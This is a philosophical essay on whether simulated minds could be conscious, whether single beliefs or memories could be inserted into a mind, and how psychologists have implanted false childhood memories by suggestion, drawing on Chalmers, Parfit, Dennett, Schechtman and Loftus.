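Chalmers' rule is that a mapping must hold for everything the machine could have done, including its responses to inputs that did not occur. Suppose the two-state machine has a button that stops it from switching. At 12:03 it is in state B, and if somebody holds the button down for a minute, it will still be in B at 12:04. The clock has no such button, so its hand will move on to 4, which is labeled A. The mapping therefore fails the rule even if nobody presses the button, because pressing it would have kept the machine in B while the clock moved on to A.

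The rock is a weaker case than the clock because Putnam's labels cover only the states that the rock happened to pass through, and a slightly warmer draught would have sent it through different ones. A clock moves reliably from one position to the next.

Chalmers concedes that Putnam's argument can be partly repaired. A clock with a dial, a part that stays wherever someone sets it, implements every finite machine that has no inputs. He concludes that such machines are too simple to describe a mind. Machines with inputs are harder to fake, but still too easy, because any device implements one if it produces the right outputs, records every input and has a dial. A box that always prints 0 and has such a record and dial would count as running a program that checks whether each number is prime and then prints 0 regardless.

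Chalmers therefore moves to machines whose state is a long list of separate values, for example one for each neuron. Each value must correspond to its own physical region, and the system must respond correctly to every combination of values. A fake is still conceivable, but every part of it would have to record the entire previous state of every part. With only three parts, the system would triple in size at each step and be about 5 × 10^47 times its original size after a hundred steps, so it could not exist in practice. Chalmers admits that even its logical possibility is troubling, and he leaves others to find the further condition that would exclude it.

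The requirement for separate regions is a particular problem for simulated minds, because an ordinary computer moves its data around. The number representing a neuron may be in one part of memory now and another part later, with a pointer tracking its location. Chalmers suggests that such a computer implements a more complicated machine, which has a purely mathematical relation to the one we are interested in. If no such repair works, a brain simulation on an ordinary computer would not have the brain's organisation by his own definition.

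Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, objects that responses which never happen cannot matter to experience. He imagines a robot that supposedly sees a red square because of the program it runs. The square stays in front of its camera, so the parts of the program that handle other inputs never run. Engineers delete these parts one at a time until the robot is clockwork that can only report red. If responses that never happen do matter, as Chalmers holds, the robot's experience must disappear at some point, yet each deletion removes only code the robot was not using. Bishop finds this incredible. He concludes that the clockwork robot would have whatever experience the original had, and so would any rock, which he takes as a reason to deny that running a program could explain experience at all.

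Chalmers answered that the clockwork robot is no longer sensitive to its input. Bishop replies that if a fault left the original robot's image store permanently showing a red square, that robot would be equally insensitive, but its experience would not change. But the faulty robot would still respond if someone changed the contents of the store, whereas the clockwork robot would not. Chalmers similarly points out that the visual cortex of a person who is blind, deaf and paralysed would still respond to stimulation.

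It seems odd that an idle part could contribute to a present experience, but this is mainly a problem for programs that list each case separately. In a brain, many neurons that are now responding to red would respond differently to green, so removing their response to green would mean altering cells that are active now.

### Lerchner's mapmaker

In *The Abstraction Fallacy* (March 2026), Lerchner, a Google DeepMind researcher writing in a personal capacity, revived the observer-relativity argument in a form that does not depend on rocks. The argument is roughly as follows.

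1. Computation is the manipulation of symbols from a finite alphabet, such as 0 and 1.
2. At the scale of brains and chips, physical quantities vary continuously. A transistor may settle near five volts by itself, but counting every voltage in some range as the same "1" is a further act, which he calls alphabetization.
3. Only someone who already has concepts can perform this act, and concepts come from experience. A person forms the concept of red by extracting what many experiences of red have in common.
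4. Computation therefore presupposes an experiencing "mapmaker", so it cannot be what produces experience in the first place.

He gives the example of a device that steps through a fixed series of voltages. Depending on how the voltages are decoded, the series could be a melody, the same melody backwards or a stream of share prices, and nothing in the voltages favours one reading over the others. He also argues that the meaning of a symbol has no effects inside a machine, because a logic gate switches when a voltage crosses a threshold, whatever that voltage represents. He concludes that a computer can simulate experience without having any, just as a graphics chip that simulates photosynthesis makes no glucose. He thinks a synthetic system might have experience, but only because of its physical constitution and never because of its program.

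The second step is open to challenge. A logic gate responds in the same way to slightly different voltages whether or not anyone knows its purpose. People choose to call the upper range "1", but the gate's behaviour groups those voltages together. The melody example shows that the voltages do not determine what they represent. Someone who thinks that experience depends on a pattern of causes can accept this, because the pattern is the same whether people interpret the voltages as a tune or as share prices.

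The third step seems to confuse what it takes to describe a process with what it takes for the process to happen. Engineers needed concepts to design computers, and biologists needed them to describe digestion, but animals digested food long before there were biologists. Lerchner would say that digestion is a physical process and computation is not, but that is the point in dispute, since Chalmers' conditions for implementing a computation do not include an interpreter. Lerchner also makes felt experience part of having a concept. He says that when a program sorts data into groups unaided, a group formed without any experience of red is only an address in a mathematical space. Anyone who thinks that having a concept means being able to sort, infer and remember will disagree.

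Lerchner's point about causes applies equally to brains. A neuron fires because the voltage across its membrane crosses a threshold, not because anything hurts. He holds that experience in a brain is physical and so has physical effects, but a functionalist can say the same about a chip. Lerchner replies that the chip would then have to be conscious because of its material, whatever algorithm it ran. This doesn't follow, because different programs put the same chip through different patterns of physical activity, and experience could depend on the pattern.

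If Lerchner is nevertheless right, no digital computer contains anyone to deceive, and Agent Smith would have no more experience than the virtual patient. Simulators who wanted to deceive someone would need a brain in a vat or a synthetic material with the right physical properties.

### Kanai and Ma's conditional result

Kanai and Ma (June 2026) agree that interpreting a machine cannot make it conscious. They distinguish three relations that people tend to conflate when they use the word "simulation".

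A computer externally simulates a brain if an observer interprets the computer's states as representing the brain's, as meteorologists read certain numbers as pressure and wind speed. A system implements a computation if its physical states correspond to computational states so that every transition matches, across the whole range of inputs and disturbances and not only on one recorded run. It intrinsically realises the computation if those computational states are also its own, which requires each group of physical states that counts as one computational state to make a real difference to how the system behaves and responds to interference. The same machine can externally simulate a brain, implement the brain's computation and intrinsically realise it, so calling the machine a simulation does not show that it lacks the brain's organisation.

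They list several conditions for a grouping to be the system's own. One is that the current group and the input must together determine the next group, whatever the exact physical state. A logic gate satisfies this, because "above the threshold" is enough to predict what it will do. This condition answers Lerchner's second step fairly directly.

The internal parts matter too. Suppose a system has two stored bits, x and y, and a one-bit input u. At each step, the new x is the old y, and the new y is the old x, flipped if u is 1. The system outputs x. If it starts with x = 0 and y = 1 and the input stays at 0, the output alternates 0, 1, 0, 1. If someone holds y at 0, the output stays at 0.

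Kanai and Ma compare three devices that all give the correct outputs. The first has two registers that it rewrites at every step. The second is a long one-way circuit with a fresh pair of components for each step, up to some fixed number of steps. The third is a table listing the correct output for every possible history of inputs. Only the first device has a single part that stores the variable y throughout and that an experimenter could fix at 0. In the circuit, she would have to fix a series of parts, one for each step, and the table has no part for y at all. The example leaves open whether these differences in internal organisation matter to experience.

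Kanai and Ma's main result assumes that some property of experience, Q, depends only on a system's intrinsic causal organisation, K. Then Q(P) = F(K(P)) for any system P, where F is a fixed rule. If a machine M has the same organisation as a brain B, then K(M) matches K(B), and so Q(M) = Q(B). Kanai and Ma acknowledge that this follows almost at once from the definitions, and that the difficulty is all in the premise about Q and in what counts as the same organisation. They add an approximate version for real machines, which never match a brain exactly. If the two organisations differ by less than ε, and experience changes by at most L units for each unit of difference in organisation, then the experiences differ by less than Lε. This assumes that a small change in organisation never makes a large difference to experience.

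They also respond to the philosopher Tim Maudlin's version of the worry about idle machinery. They argue that a part counts only if it helps to produce the system's current state. The register holding y counts because the device reads and rewrites it at every step, but a disconnected backup does not.

The definitions exclude a file containing a brain's complete wiring diagram. They also exclude a film of a brain, because nothing in the film would respond differently to a different input. It remains open whether an ordinary computer running a detailed brain simulation would meet them, partly because a system may have several intrinsic organisations at different scales, such as those of its transistors and its simulated neurons. Kanai and Ma offer no principle for deciding which scale matters to experience. If the scale of the simulated neurons matters, and the machine reproduces the brain's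 organisation at that scale, then the simulation contains someone who can be wrong about where she is. Otherwise, by these definitions, the simulation is only a very detailed model of a person.

### The integrated information objection

According to integrated information theory (IIT), experience depends on a physical system's causal power over itself, in particular on how much more the whole system constrains its own past and future states than its parts do separately. Under the theory's exclusion rule, experience exists only at the scale where this integration is greatest.

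Kanai and Ma report that in 2024 Findlay and colleagues applied IIT to a conventional computer, which keeps its program in memory, simulating another system made of simple on-off units. According to IIT, the two differed in experience despite being fully equivalent in function, because the computer's hardware has a different causal structure from the system it simulates. The same reasoning suggests that a computer could simulate the astronomer's brain perfectly, and print out her complaints of a headache, without anyone feeling the headache. A machine whose physical components acted on one another as her neurons do might feel it, so simulators who wanted an astronomer who has experiences would have to build that kind of hardware.

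Kanai and Ma reply that treating the hardware elements as the basic units is itself a choice made from outside, since some combination of elements might capture the computer's own organisation better. They also argue that if a system can have experience at more than one scale, contrary to the exclusion principle, a simulation might have it at the scale of the simulated neurons, whatever is true of the transistors. They claim only that the answer for simulations depends on exclusion, not that exclusion is false. The answer would be hard to test, because the original system and its simulation would give identical reports.

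### Timing and oscillations

Godfrey-Smith has a more biological reason for doubt. Chalmers often begins from a perfect simulation of a brain, one that includes every process that affects how the brain functions. Godfrey-Smith thinks that "perfect" has no clear meaning here. If some process takes a millisecond longer in the copy, that is a tiny functional difference. He thinks it may also be a difference in experience, even if the person could never detect it, because one experience lasted slightly longer. A copy can therefore only be similar to the original to some degree.

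Godfrey-Smith's positive view draws on the work of Bruno van Swinderen, who studies fly brains. Neurons send one another brief electrical pulses called spikes. Brains also have slower, large-scale oscillations, in which ions move rhythmically across the membranes of many cells without setting off spikes. The oscillations make spikes more or less likely, and the spikes also affect the oscillations. A neuron may contribute to one group's activity if it fires at one moment and to another group's if it fires slightly later. Godfrey-Smith suspects that experience depends on spikes and oscillations together, but he describes this as the bet he would make and does not claim to have shown that experience requires biology.

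A program could include the oscillations by storing a grid of numbers and updating them very quickly. Godfrey-Smith thinks this would only represent the process, and that something in the machine would have to oscillate, with parts that stand in the right physical relations to one another.

Timing alone does not seem to support this conclusion. A simulation that takes an hour to compute one second of brain activity can still put every simulated spike in the right order and at the right simulated interval, so a neuron that should fire with a particular group still will. The conclusion depends on whether an oscillation has to be physically present, like the water in a storm, or whether the machine only has to reproduce the same pattern of dependence. He bets on the first, which is reasonable, but the evidence that oscillations matter to brains does not decide between the two, because a functionalist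 can include them in the simulation.

If he is right, simulators might still create minds, but they would have to build something physically much more like a brain. He points out that simulated minds take few resources to create only if software can be conscious. If it can't, civilisations interested in simulating minds would run far fewer simulations, which weakens Bostrom's reason for thinking that most people with experiences like ours might be simulated.

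### Replacing neurons one at a time

Chalmers has long defended the opposite view with a thought experiment from the mid-1990s. Surgeons replace a person's neurons one by one with silicon chips until her whole brain is silicon. Each chip gives the same outputs as the neuron it replaced for the same inputs, so she behaves exactly as before.

If silicon cannot support experience, she must have lost hers at some stage of the replacement. It might have vanished when the surgeons replaced one particular neuron, but it is hard to believe that replacing one cell among tens of billions could end it. Or it might have faded, so that halfway through she sees a dull pink where she used to see bright red. She would still say, sincerely and with her reasoning intact, that the red was as bright as ever. Chalmers finds it implausible that a rational person could be so wrong about her own experience, and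 concludes that her experience probably would not fade.

Schwitzgebel's evidence about introspection weakens this argument, since people seem to make large mistakes about their current experience. But careful attention can apparently correct some of those mistakes, whereas the woman with the chips could never discover hers. Her insistence that the red is bright is also poor evidence, as an illusionist would point out, because the chips guarantee that she will say so. The argument therefore depends on how implausible it is that someone's experience could differ so much from their judgment of it.

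Godfrey-Smith denies that a person would behave exactly as before if parts of her brain were replaced. New materials would slightly change the timing of her brain's activity, and so her behaviour, by a millisecond or by a millimetre in the movement of a hand. These differences would add up as more parts were replaced, and he sees no reason to assume that her experience would be unaffected. This is a fair objection to the claim that her behaviour would stay exactly the same, but it does not make it likely that her experience would fade. Tiredness and coffee also change people's reaction times by milliseconds, and nobody takes this as a sign that their experience is fading.

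Lerchner objects that a neuron does more than receive and send signals. He compares the chip to a mechanical heart, which pumps blood but does not release a living heart's hormones, and says that patients with such devices often have subtle health problems as a result. A chip that copies only a neuron's firing would leave out its metabolism, which he thinks experience partly consists of. Chalmers can require the chips to reproduce any effects the missing chemistry has on other neurons. If it has no effects, Lerchner needs some other reason to think that experience depends on it.

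The thought experiment also gives less reason to believe in a conscious program than in a conscious silicon brain. Replacing her neurons one for one produces a silicon brain, with billions of chips wired together as the neurons were, not a program running on a shared processor. A supporter of IIT could agree that the silicon brain is conscious and deny that the program is. To reach a pure sim, the surgeons would then have to replace the chips with a single computer that computed what each chip would have done. One could argue again that experience should not disappear along the way, but this second series of replacements changes the physical causal structure that IIT's supporters think matters.

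### Whether there would be anyone to deceive

These doubts don't affect Neo, whose brain is biological, but they may give an ordinary person a way to rule out being a pure sim. If programs feel nothing and she has a toothache, she is not a program. The reasoning is valid, and it works even if all her memories are false, because it uses only a present pain. But it is no stronger than her reasons for thinking programs feel nothing. It also doesn't rule out that she is a brain in a vat.

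A simulated copy of her would produce the same argument, word for word. If programs feel nothing, the copy's claim to have a toothache is false, and nobody feels convinced by it. It is less clear whether the copy has a false belief. On Lerchner's view, it has no concepts and so presumably no beliefs. IIT is a theory of experience, so one can accept it and still say that the copy has beliefs in a functional sense, as states that store information, guide what it says and change in response to evidence. Simulators could deceive it in that sense even if it felt nothing. To stop a simulated physicist from reporting an anomaly, they would have to make the same changes to these states whether or not the physicist was conscious.

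## Whether a single belief or memory can be inserted on its own

Suppose simulators can change any state of a mind and want to give someone one false belief without changing the rest of her mind. Dennett argues that even they could not do this, because a belief cannot exist without many others.

### The brother in Cleveland

In Big Think's *Why We Can't Think Outside the Belief Box*, Dennett starts from the natural idea that the brain stores beliefs as sentences. On this view, someone who learns that giraffes are mammals has mental words for "giraffe" and "mammal" joined somewhere in her head. If so, a clever enough neurosurgeon could add a false sentence, and Dennett imagines one writing "I have an older brother living in Cleveland" into a patient's brain.

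When the patient wakes, somebody asks whether she has any siblings, and she says she has an older brother living in Cleveland. They then ask his name and job, but the surgeon inserted nothing about either. Perhaps she makes up an answer, saying his name is Alfonso and he drives a taxi. People with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder, invent answers in this way. Or perhaps she knows she is an only child and is shocked at what she has just said.

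If she is shocked, Dennett concludes that what the surgeon implanted was never a belief, since it vanished as soon as she thought about it. If she keeps repeating the sentence while insisting that she is an only child, he would say that something in her brain had made her fixate on the sentence without believing it. If she invents Alfonso, she may well believe that she has a brother, but the surgeon has given her something that generates a whole set of beliefs rather than a single one.

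The argument from vanishing is inadequate because a brief belief can still be real. Someone who wakes up thinking it is Monday, and remembers a few seconds later that it is Sunday, did believe that it was Monday. Dennett could reply that her belief already had connections, because she was worrying about missing her train to work. So whether something is a belief depends on its connections with other beliefs rather than on how long it lasts.

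The patient also doesn't need to know her brother's name. If a woman's aunt tells her that she has an older brother in Cleveland, she can believe it without knowing anything else about him. If somebody asks for his name, she can explain that she only heard about him yesterday. The patient has no such explanation, but the surgeon might be able to supply one by adding a memory of a conversation with her aunt. The surgeon would then be inserting more than one belief, but far less than a whole childhood with a brother. That might be enough until somebody asks the aunt, who would not remember the conversation.

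### Mrs T and the assassination

Stich (1983), in *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, describes Mrs T, who had worked for his family when he was a child. As a young woman, she followed politics closely, and the assassination of President William McKinley in 1901 shocked her deeply. In her seventies, she began to lose her memory, though her reasoning seemed as sharp as ever. Eventually she could no longer remember what a president did or who George Washington was.

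A few weeks before she died, Stich asked her whether she remembered what had happened to McKinley, and she said, "Oh, yes. He was assassinated." But she didn't know whether he was alive or dead, what an assassination was, or whether an assassinated person dies. She couldn't remember what dying was, or say whether she had died herself.

Stich reports that nearly everyone he asked thought Mrs T no longer believed that McKinley was assassinated. His survey was informal and concerned an idealised case in which her illness erased her memories and harmed nothing else. He also warns that people's intuitions about such cases change with the wording of the question.

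He adds a case in which someone gains an isolated sentence. Future scientists have a rich new theory, part of which they express by saying, "Hydrogen atoms are single-petaled superheterodyning negentropy flowers." Through a strange accident, a man living today ends up with this sentence in his head and sometimes says it aloud. Few people would say he shares the scientists' belief.

Unlike this man and Mrs T, Dennett's patient knows what a brother is and where Cleveland is, so she understands the sentence. But none of her other beliefs support it, and many contradict it. A simulator can avoid Mrs T's problem by inserting beliefs about familiar things, but this does not avoid the patient's problem.

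### Whether some beliefs stand alone

Dennett and Stich's cases support belief holism, the thesis that a belief has content only through its connections with many other beliefs. The strongest rival view is that some beliefs can have content without these connections. One defense of this view is that only potential connections matter. A man who has never heard of Socrates can believe that all men are mortal, because he would infer that Socrates was mortal if he learned that Socrates was a man. Similarly, if somebody had restored Mrs T's other memories, she would have concluded from her sentence about McKinley that he was dead, so on this account she still believed what she said.

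Stich uses her case as evidence that this account doesn't match the ordinary notion of belief. A defender of the account could accept that and still think that what a stored sentence would do matters more than what people call it. The difference matters to a simulator, because a sentence that does nothing by itself could become an ordinary belief once he added others around it.

Another view is that the content of a mental state depends on relations to the world. Jerry Fodor argued that a thought is about cows because of how it depends causally on cows, whatever else the thinker believes about them. Bernecker (2011), in *Further thoughts on memory*, similarly holds that the content of a mental state depends on the person's systematic relations to her physical and social surroundings. On this view, Mrs T's "McKinley" could still refer to McKinley, because she had learned the name from people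 who were talking about him. The patient's "Cleveland" already refers to Cleveland, so the surgeon could use it in a new sentence without rebuilding everything the patient knows about Ohio.

A common argument against holism is that if a belief's content depended on all of a person's other beliefs, hardly any two people would share a belief, and no one would keep the same belief after learning something new. Stich's example of future scientists suggests a milder version of holism. The scientists believe that the airship *Hindenburg* exploded because it was filled with hydrogen, but their beliefs about hydrogen are radically different from ours. When people are asked whether this is the same belief as ours, they tend to answer "yes and no". If sameness of content comes in degrees, a belief can lose a few of its connections to other beliefs and remain nearly the same, while one that has lost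 almost all of them, like Mrs T's, hardly counts as the same belief.

Holism about content also doesn't determine how the brain stores beliefs. Stich and two colleagues later argued that common sense treats beliefs as "functionally discrete", so that one can ask whether a particular belief caused a particular action. A belief could be discrete in this sense, with its own place in the brain, and still depend on other beliefs for its content. The surgeon could then find the right place and still fail to produce the belief he wanted.

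### What the patient would have to give up

The patient's difficulty can be put in terms of three sentences.

- p: My parents told me that I am an only child.
- q: What they told me about this is true.
- b: I have a brother.

Together, p and q imply that b is false. If she believes p and q and the surgeon inserts b, she has to give up at least one of the three to be consistent.

The standard theory of how a rational person should revise her beliefs dates from a 1985 paper by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, and is called AGM after their initials. Let K be the set of her beliefs and all their logical consequences, and let K\*b be the set she has after accepting a belief b. AGM has six basic conditions.

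1. **Closure:** K\*b includes everything that follows from its members.
2. **Success:** K\*b includes b.
3. **Inclusion:** K\*b includes nothing that does not follow from K and b together.
4. **Vacuity:** If K does not contain the denial of b, she adds b and its consequences and gives up nothing.
5. **Consistency:** K\*b contains no contradiction, unless b is itself contradictory.
6. **Extensionality:** Logically equivalent sentences lead to the same revision.

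Success means that she keeps b. Closure and consistency then mean that she cannot keep both p and q, but the conditions allow her to give up either or both. She could even discard all her old beliefs and keep only b and what follows from it. To determine which beliefs she gives up, AGM theorists add a ranking of how reluctant she is to give up each one, which they call entrenchment. This ranking has to come from her because it doesn't follow from logic.

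| What she gives up | What she then has to explain |
|---|---|
| q, that her parents told the truth | Why they lied, or how they failed to know about their own son |
| p, that they told her she is an only child | Why she seems to remember them saying so |
| b, the inserted belief | Why she ever thought she had a brother |

Giving up b would violate AGM's success postulate, but an actual patient doesn't have to follow AGM. She has evidence for p and q but none for b, so b is the obvious one to give up, as Dennett's patient does when she takes back her answer. To prevent this, the surgeon would have to entrench b more deeply than p or q, and choose whether the patient will distrust her parents or her memory.

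Under the vacuity postulate of belief revision, a person can add a belief without giving up any others if nothing she already believes contradicts it, which makes the belief easier to insert. For example, a woman who grew up in an orphanage and knows nothing about her family could come to believe that she has a brother. Simulators would therefore do well to insert beliefs of this kind.

Erasing a belief raises a similar problem. Suppose Bostrom's director removes the astronomer's belief that a patch of stars was missing. If she still believes that her log reports missing stars and that her log is accurate, she will infer again that they were missing. The director has to remove one of those two beliefs too.

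People are less consistent than AGM requires. The philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He had never considered the three beliefs together. An inserted belief could persist for years in the same way, as long as the person never thought about it alongside the beliefs it contradicted.

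### Remembering someone else's Venice

An episodic memory might seem easier to insert than a belief, because the simulators could copy it in full from somebody who had the experience. The recipient would have what Shoemaker (1970) named a "quasi-memory" in *Persons and Their Pasts*. A person can remember an event only if she was aware of it herself at the time, but she quasi-remembers it if her present state corresponds to somebody's past awareness of the event and was caused by that awareness in the right way. Ordinary memories are therefore quasi-memories of events that the person was aware of herself.

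Shoemaker points out that some memories seem to rule out mistaking somebody else for oneself. Suppose a man remembers John shouting that President Johnson should be impeached. His memory could be accurate and he could still be wrong about who shouted, because it could have been somebody who looked like John. But if he accurately remembers shouting it himself, he can't have mistaken somebody else for himself. If he could quasi-remember other people's actions, he could make that mistake. According to Roache's *A defence of quasi-memory* (2006), a person who quasi-remembers doing something can infer only that somebody did it.

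The best-known example is in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Jane agrees to let surgeons copy some of Paul's memory traces into her brain. When she wakes up, she seems to remember walking across a marble square, hearing gulls, and seeing a white church on an island, which she recognises from photographs as San Giorgio in Venice. She also seems to remember a fork of lightning striking both the bell tower and the red funnel of a passing tugboat. Jane has never been to Italy, but Paul goes to Venice often, and he has kept a newspaper report of the lightning.

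Parfit concludes that Jane should not dismiss all this as a delusion, because she knows part of what it was like to be Paul that day. An objector might say that the memory is partly false, because it presents Jane as the one who saw the lightning. Parfit replies that Jane need not believe she saw it, even if the scene comes to her as something she saw. People automatically believe that an ordinary memory is of their own experience, but he thinks this belief is separable from the memory.

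Jane can separate them because she knows about the operation. If the surgeons had copied the traces while she slept and told her nothing, she would presumably have taken the memory for her own. The implanted memory would then have been accurate about Venice but wrong about who was there. She might still have noticed that she couldn't remember the flight, the hotel or anyone who had gone with her.

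### Whether a memory survives the move

The philosopher Marya Schechtman has argued since 1990 that a memory like Paul's could not move to another mind intact. She was objecting to how Parfit and others use quasi-memory in theories of personal identity. They want to define being the same person partly in terms of memory, but that would be circular, because a genuine memory must already belong to the person who had the experience. They hoped to avoid this circularity by using quasi-memory, which doesn't have to belong to that person.

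Philosophy of Play's *Schechtman on Personhood and Personal Identity* sets out her objection as a dilemma. Suppose Paul was in Venice with his wife, they had quarrelled at breakfast, and the church reminded him of his father, who used to draw it. If the surgeons copy only the sights and sounds, Jane gets an arbitrary scene that includes a woman she has never seen and leaves out most of what Paul remembers. If they copy everything, Jane seems to remember her own wife and father's drawings, and she is deluded.

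This dilemma is a serious problem for a theorist who wants to define identity without presupposing it, but simulators would be happy for Jane to be deluded. Their difficulty is that the more of Paul's memory they preserve, the more of Paul they have to copy into Jane. The memory of the quarrel makes little sense without a marriage, which in turn makes little sense without the rest of Paul's life.

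Bernecker rejects the idea that a memory's content depends on its place in a whole psychology. He cites cases of amnesia and multiple personality, and a patient, R.B., who had a serious head injury in a car accident. Afterwards, R.B. could answer questions about where he had lived and gone to school, but he said, "I did not own any memories that came before my injury." His past seemed to him like the story of how his parents met. His sense of ownership came back one memory at a time, and after about eight months all the memories felt like his again.

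Klein and Nichols, in *Memory and the Sense of Personal Identity*, conclude that one component of the mind supplies the content of a memory and another supplies the sense that it is one's own. If they are right, simulators might be able to give Jane the scene and the sense of ownership separately. Roache, in *Memory and Mineness in Personal Identity*, replies that R.B.'s memories can't plausibly be described as ordinary ones that lack only "mineness". R.B. compared his past to facts about the Civil War, which suggests that more was missing than ownership, but he also said that he was remembering scenes and not facts. The memories he lost and regained ownership of were his own, so his case isn't an example of someone coming to experience a stranger's memories as their own.

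Schechtman (2011), in *Memory and identity*, grants Bernecker that some memories don't presuppose personal identity, but holds that the ones theories of identity rely on do. According to Bernecker, she means autobiographical memories of experiences. A simulator could probably give Jane a stranger's memory of how a tugboat looks more easily than a stranger's memory of a wedding.

Schechtman also raises what she calls the engineering version of her argument. If the brain stores many memories on the same connections between neurons, with each memory spread over a large number of them, it seems impossible to transplant only a few memories. In that case, no one could cut out a piece of Paul's brain that contains only his memory of Venice, but someone might still be able to add the memory by making small changes to a vast number of Jane's connections. It would be difficult to do this without disturbing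 her other memories, a problem that researchers also face when they edit single facts in language models.

Schechtman (2024) argues in *Personal identity and mental time travel* that the idea of copying memory traces is unrealistic. Psychologists now largely agree that people reconstruct past events each time they remember them, partly from general knowledge. Someone might remember a colleague at a particular faculty meeting because he is nearly always there, though he missed that one. This supports Schechtman's claim that Paul's memory would change in Jane's mind, but it could also help a deceiver, because Jane might fill the gaps with details from her own life and replace the unfamiliar wife with a friend.

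### How far an edit has to spread

Belief holism makes small edits difficult, but simulators could still rewrite everything connected with the belief they want to insert. They could give the patient memories of growing up with her brother, of the reason for their last argument, and of her parents having two children. As with the astronomer's log, they would also have to change the photographs and the parents themselves.

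Dennett allows that a surgeon might insert something that generated all the needed beliefs. Ordinary learning works a little like this. The woman who hears about her brother from her aunt adjusts her other beliefs herself. A simulator might similarly insert one well-entrenched belief and leave her to work out the rest, though he could not be sure what she would conclude.

The simulators don't have to rewrite everything in her mind either. Her belief that seven is a prime number can stay the same whether or not she has a brother. A very strong form of holism would imply that the content of this belief changed slightly too, but it would also have changed when she learned what was for lunch. Changes that small wouldn't prevent simulators from editing her mind if they don't prevent ordinary learning.

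Some false beliefs would require much more rewriting than others. Simulators could convince a chemist who is an only child that she has a brother while leaving most of her knowledge of chemistry unchanged. To convince her that there are no atoms, they would have to change most of what she knows about chemistry and much of her memory of studying it. Convincing her that she is Napoleon would mean changing almost all of her beliefs and memories.

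### Deceiving a person or replacing her

In a simplified version of an argument by the philosopher Bernard Williams, Parfit describes a surgeon who alters a prisoner's mind while the prisoner is conscious and in pain. The surgeon flips one switch that removes all the prisoner's memories, a second that makes him believe he is Napoleon and gives him memories of Napoleon's life, and a third that gives him Napoleon's character. None of these changes seems to give the prisoner a reason to expect his pain to stop, so he should dread the pain he will feel throughout. If so, he survives the changes and ends up thoroughly deceived about who he is.

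Parfit resists this conclusion with a series of cases. In the mildest, a surgeon flips a few switches, and the prisoner loses a few memories, gains a few of Napoleon's and becomes more bad-tempered. In the most extreme, none of his psychology remains. No single switch seems enough to end his life, which suggests that he survives in every case. But Parfit then imagines replacing the cells of the brain and body as well, a few more in each case, until the result is a copy of the actress Greta Garbo at thirty, made entirely of new matter. The original person clearly does not survive that, though again no single step seems enough to end his life.

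Parfit himself thinks that, somewhere in the middle, "Will that be me?" has no answer, and that someone who knows exactly which cells, memories and traits will remain knows everything there is to know. He admits that this is very hard to believe for someone who expects the resulting person to be in agony.

On this view, there may be no fact about whether simulators who rewrote most of a person had deceived her or made somebody new. The question is even harder for a computed mind, because Williams's argument relies on the same brain surviving. If simulators overwrite all the values that make up one mind with those of another, only the machine stays the same, and the result looks more like the copy of Garbo than like the prisoner. The new person would have false beliefs about her past. But if the simulators did this to change the mind of a physicist who had seen an anomaly, they would have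 removed her instead of convincing her.

The speed of the rewriting matters too. Parfit argues that a person continues to exist through overlapping chains of psychological connections, including memories. He counts memory connections as strong if, over each day, at least half as many hold as in most actual lives. If simulators replaced all the physicist's memories overnight, they would break the chain. If they replaced one percent of her original memories each day, the chain would hold, and she would still be the same person a hundred days later, with none of her original memories left. For most of that time, however, she would remember parts of two lives and could notice that they didn't fit together.

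## Changing human memories by suggestion

Psychologists have been giving people false memories since the 1990s without touching anyone's brain. They tell a person that something happened to her when she was young, and rarely talk to her for more than two hours in total.

This isn't quite tampering, because the experimenter gives her evidence, though fake, by telling her that her mother remembers the event. It is reasonable for a woman to take her mother's word about a shopping trip she went on when she was five. But if she then starts to remember the trip, her memory has added something that wasn't in the evidence. Much of the disagreement about these experiments is over how many people really start to remember and how many only take somebody's word for it.

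### How an imagined event comes to seem remembered

Because people reconstruct an event each time they remember it, someone who recalls a childhood birthday has to judge whether each piece of the scene came from the day itself, a family photograph or a parent's story. According to the source monitoring framework, an influential theory, people make this judgment partly from how a mental image feels. Images of real events tend to be rich in sights, sounds and surroundings, while imagined ones often come with some memory of the effort of imagining them. If she imagines a scene repeatedly, it becomes more detailed and comes to mind more easily, so she may mistake it for something she lived through.

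Loftus and Pickrell (1995), in *The Formation of False Memories*, describe how a false memory might form in someone who hears that she once got lost in a shopping mall. Over time she forgets that the story was only a suggestion, and it mixes with real visits to malls and with other stories about lost children, even Hansel and Gretel. When somebody asks whether she was ever lost in a mall, she pictures malls and being lost, and the combination seems like a memory.

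Suggestion can also change how people remember details of events they really saw. Loftus and Pickrell describe an experiment in which people watched a video of a killing in a town square and then read an account that called a blue vehicle white. Many later said they had seen a white vehicle. In some experiments of this kind, misled people performed 30 or 40 percentage points worse on memory than people who had not been misled.

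Believing that an event happened is different from recollecting it. As Scoboria, Wade and colleagues (2016) point out in *A Mega-analysis of Memory Reports from Eight Peer-reviewed False Memory Implantation Studies*, everyone believes that they were born but nobody recollects it. Some people also vividly recollect events that they no longer think took place. It is easy to mistake a report of a belief for a report of a recollection. Brewin and Andrews (2016), in *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*, cite a study in which two-thirds of participants seemed to claim memories of nonexistent film footage of the assassination of the Dutch politician Pim Fortuyn. When the researchers asked more detailed questions, 80 percent of these claims turned out to be reports of beliefs rather than recollections.

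### Lost in the mall

Loftus and Pickrell tested whether suggestion could produce a memory of an entire event. Most later experiments follow their procedure.

1. A researcher recruits a person together with an older relative who knows about her childhood.
2. The relative describes three real events from when she was between four and six, leaving out traumatic events and stories the family often tells. He also says where the family used to shop and who usually went along, and confirms that she never got lost there.
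3. The researcher uses these details to write a false story. In every version, the child is lost for a long time, cries, gets help from an elderly woman and finds her family again.
4. The person receives a booklet containing all four stories, with the false one always third. She reads that her relative supplied them, and writes down what she remembers of each or "I do not remember this".
5. One or two weeks later, a friendly interviewer presses her for more details. The interviewer encourages her to keep thinking about the events but not to discuss them with her relative. A similar interview follows after another week or two.
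6. The interviewer then reveals that one story was false and asks her to guess which.

One 20-year-old Vietnamese-American woman's false story was set at the K-Mart in Bremerton, Washington. In it, she ran ahead to be first in line for a blueberry ICEE, a frozen drink, and a family member found her crying to an elderly Chinese woman. The true details made the story easier to accept, and the ban on talking to relatives kept her from making the one check that would expose it.

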